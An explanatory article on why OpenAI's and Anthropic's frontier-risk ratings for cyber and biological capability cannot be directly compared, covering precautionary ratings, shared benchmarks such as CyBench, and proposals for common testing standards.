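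OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber ratings can't be compared. Anthropic tested its models' hacking abilities in 2025, but its policy set no formal levels for cyber capability. So if OpenAI rated a model High and Anthropic gave its model no cyber rating, a reader couldn't conclude that Anthropic's model was worse at hacking.

Even a shared set of thresholds wouldn't necessarily produce a fair ranking, because companies can assign a level as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for CBRN-3 to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. Two months later OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence. A high rating may therefore mean that the company is cautious, that the model is dangerous, or both.

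The two companies also revise these policies, so a comparison applies only to the versions it names. Someone using the 2025 versions could roughly rank two models across the policies on biology at the lower level, but could not rank them on cyber.

A shared test is more useful for ranking models, though it may not produce one clear winner. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges. He also reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate per token (a small unit of text) across a range of tasks at the UK AI Security Institute. The first result measures capability and the second measures efficiency, so each company can cite a test on which its model did well. Meserole warns that many public tests are becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models.

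Secrecy is only part of the reason for the mismatch. Both companies publish their thresholds, so either could have copied the other's wording. They probably chose different wording because they disagree about which dangers matter most, and because neither wants a rival to define what counts as safe. But when a company withholds the details of its tests, outsiders can't translate its ratings into a competitor's terms.

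Meserole cites two efforts to develop or standardise the companies' frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum published a report in February 2026 on managing advanced cyber risks in these frameworks. INCITS, a US committee that develops information technology standards, has a project, INCITS 594, for a common framework on risks unique to frontier AI. Meserole doesn't claim that the companies have agreed on common thresholds.

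Companies might not need to agree on thresholds to make their test results comparable. Under a common standard, each company could keep its own thresholds but run the same tests on all its major models. It would publish the number of attempts, the tools and computing power available to the model, and whether safeguards were on. For the most dangerous biological tests, an outside evaluator could check the details privately and publish only the scores. Readers could then directly compare an OpenAI model rated High with an Anthropic model, even if Anthropic had no equivalent rating.
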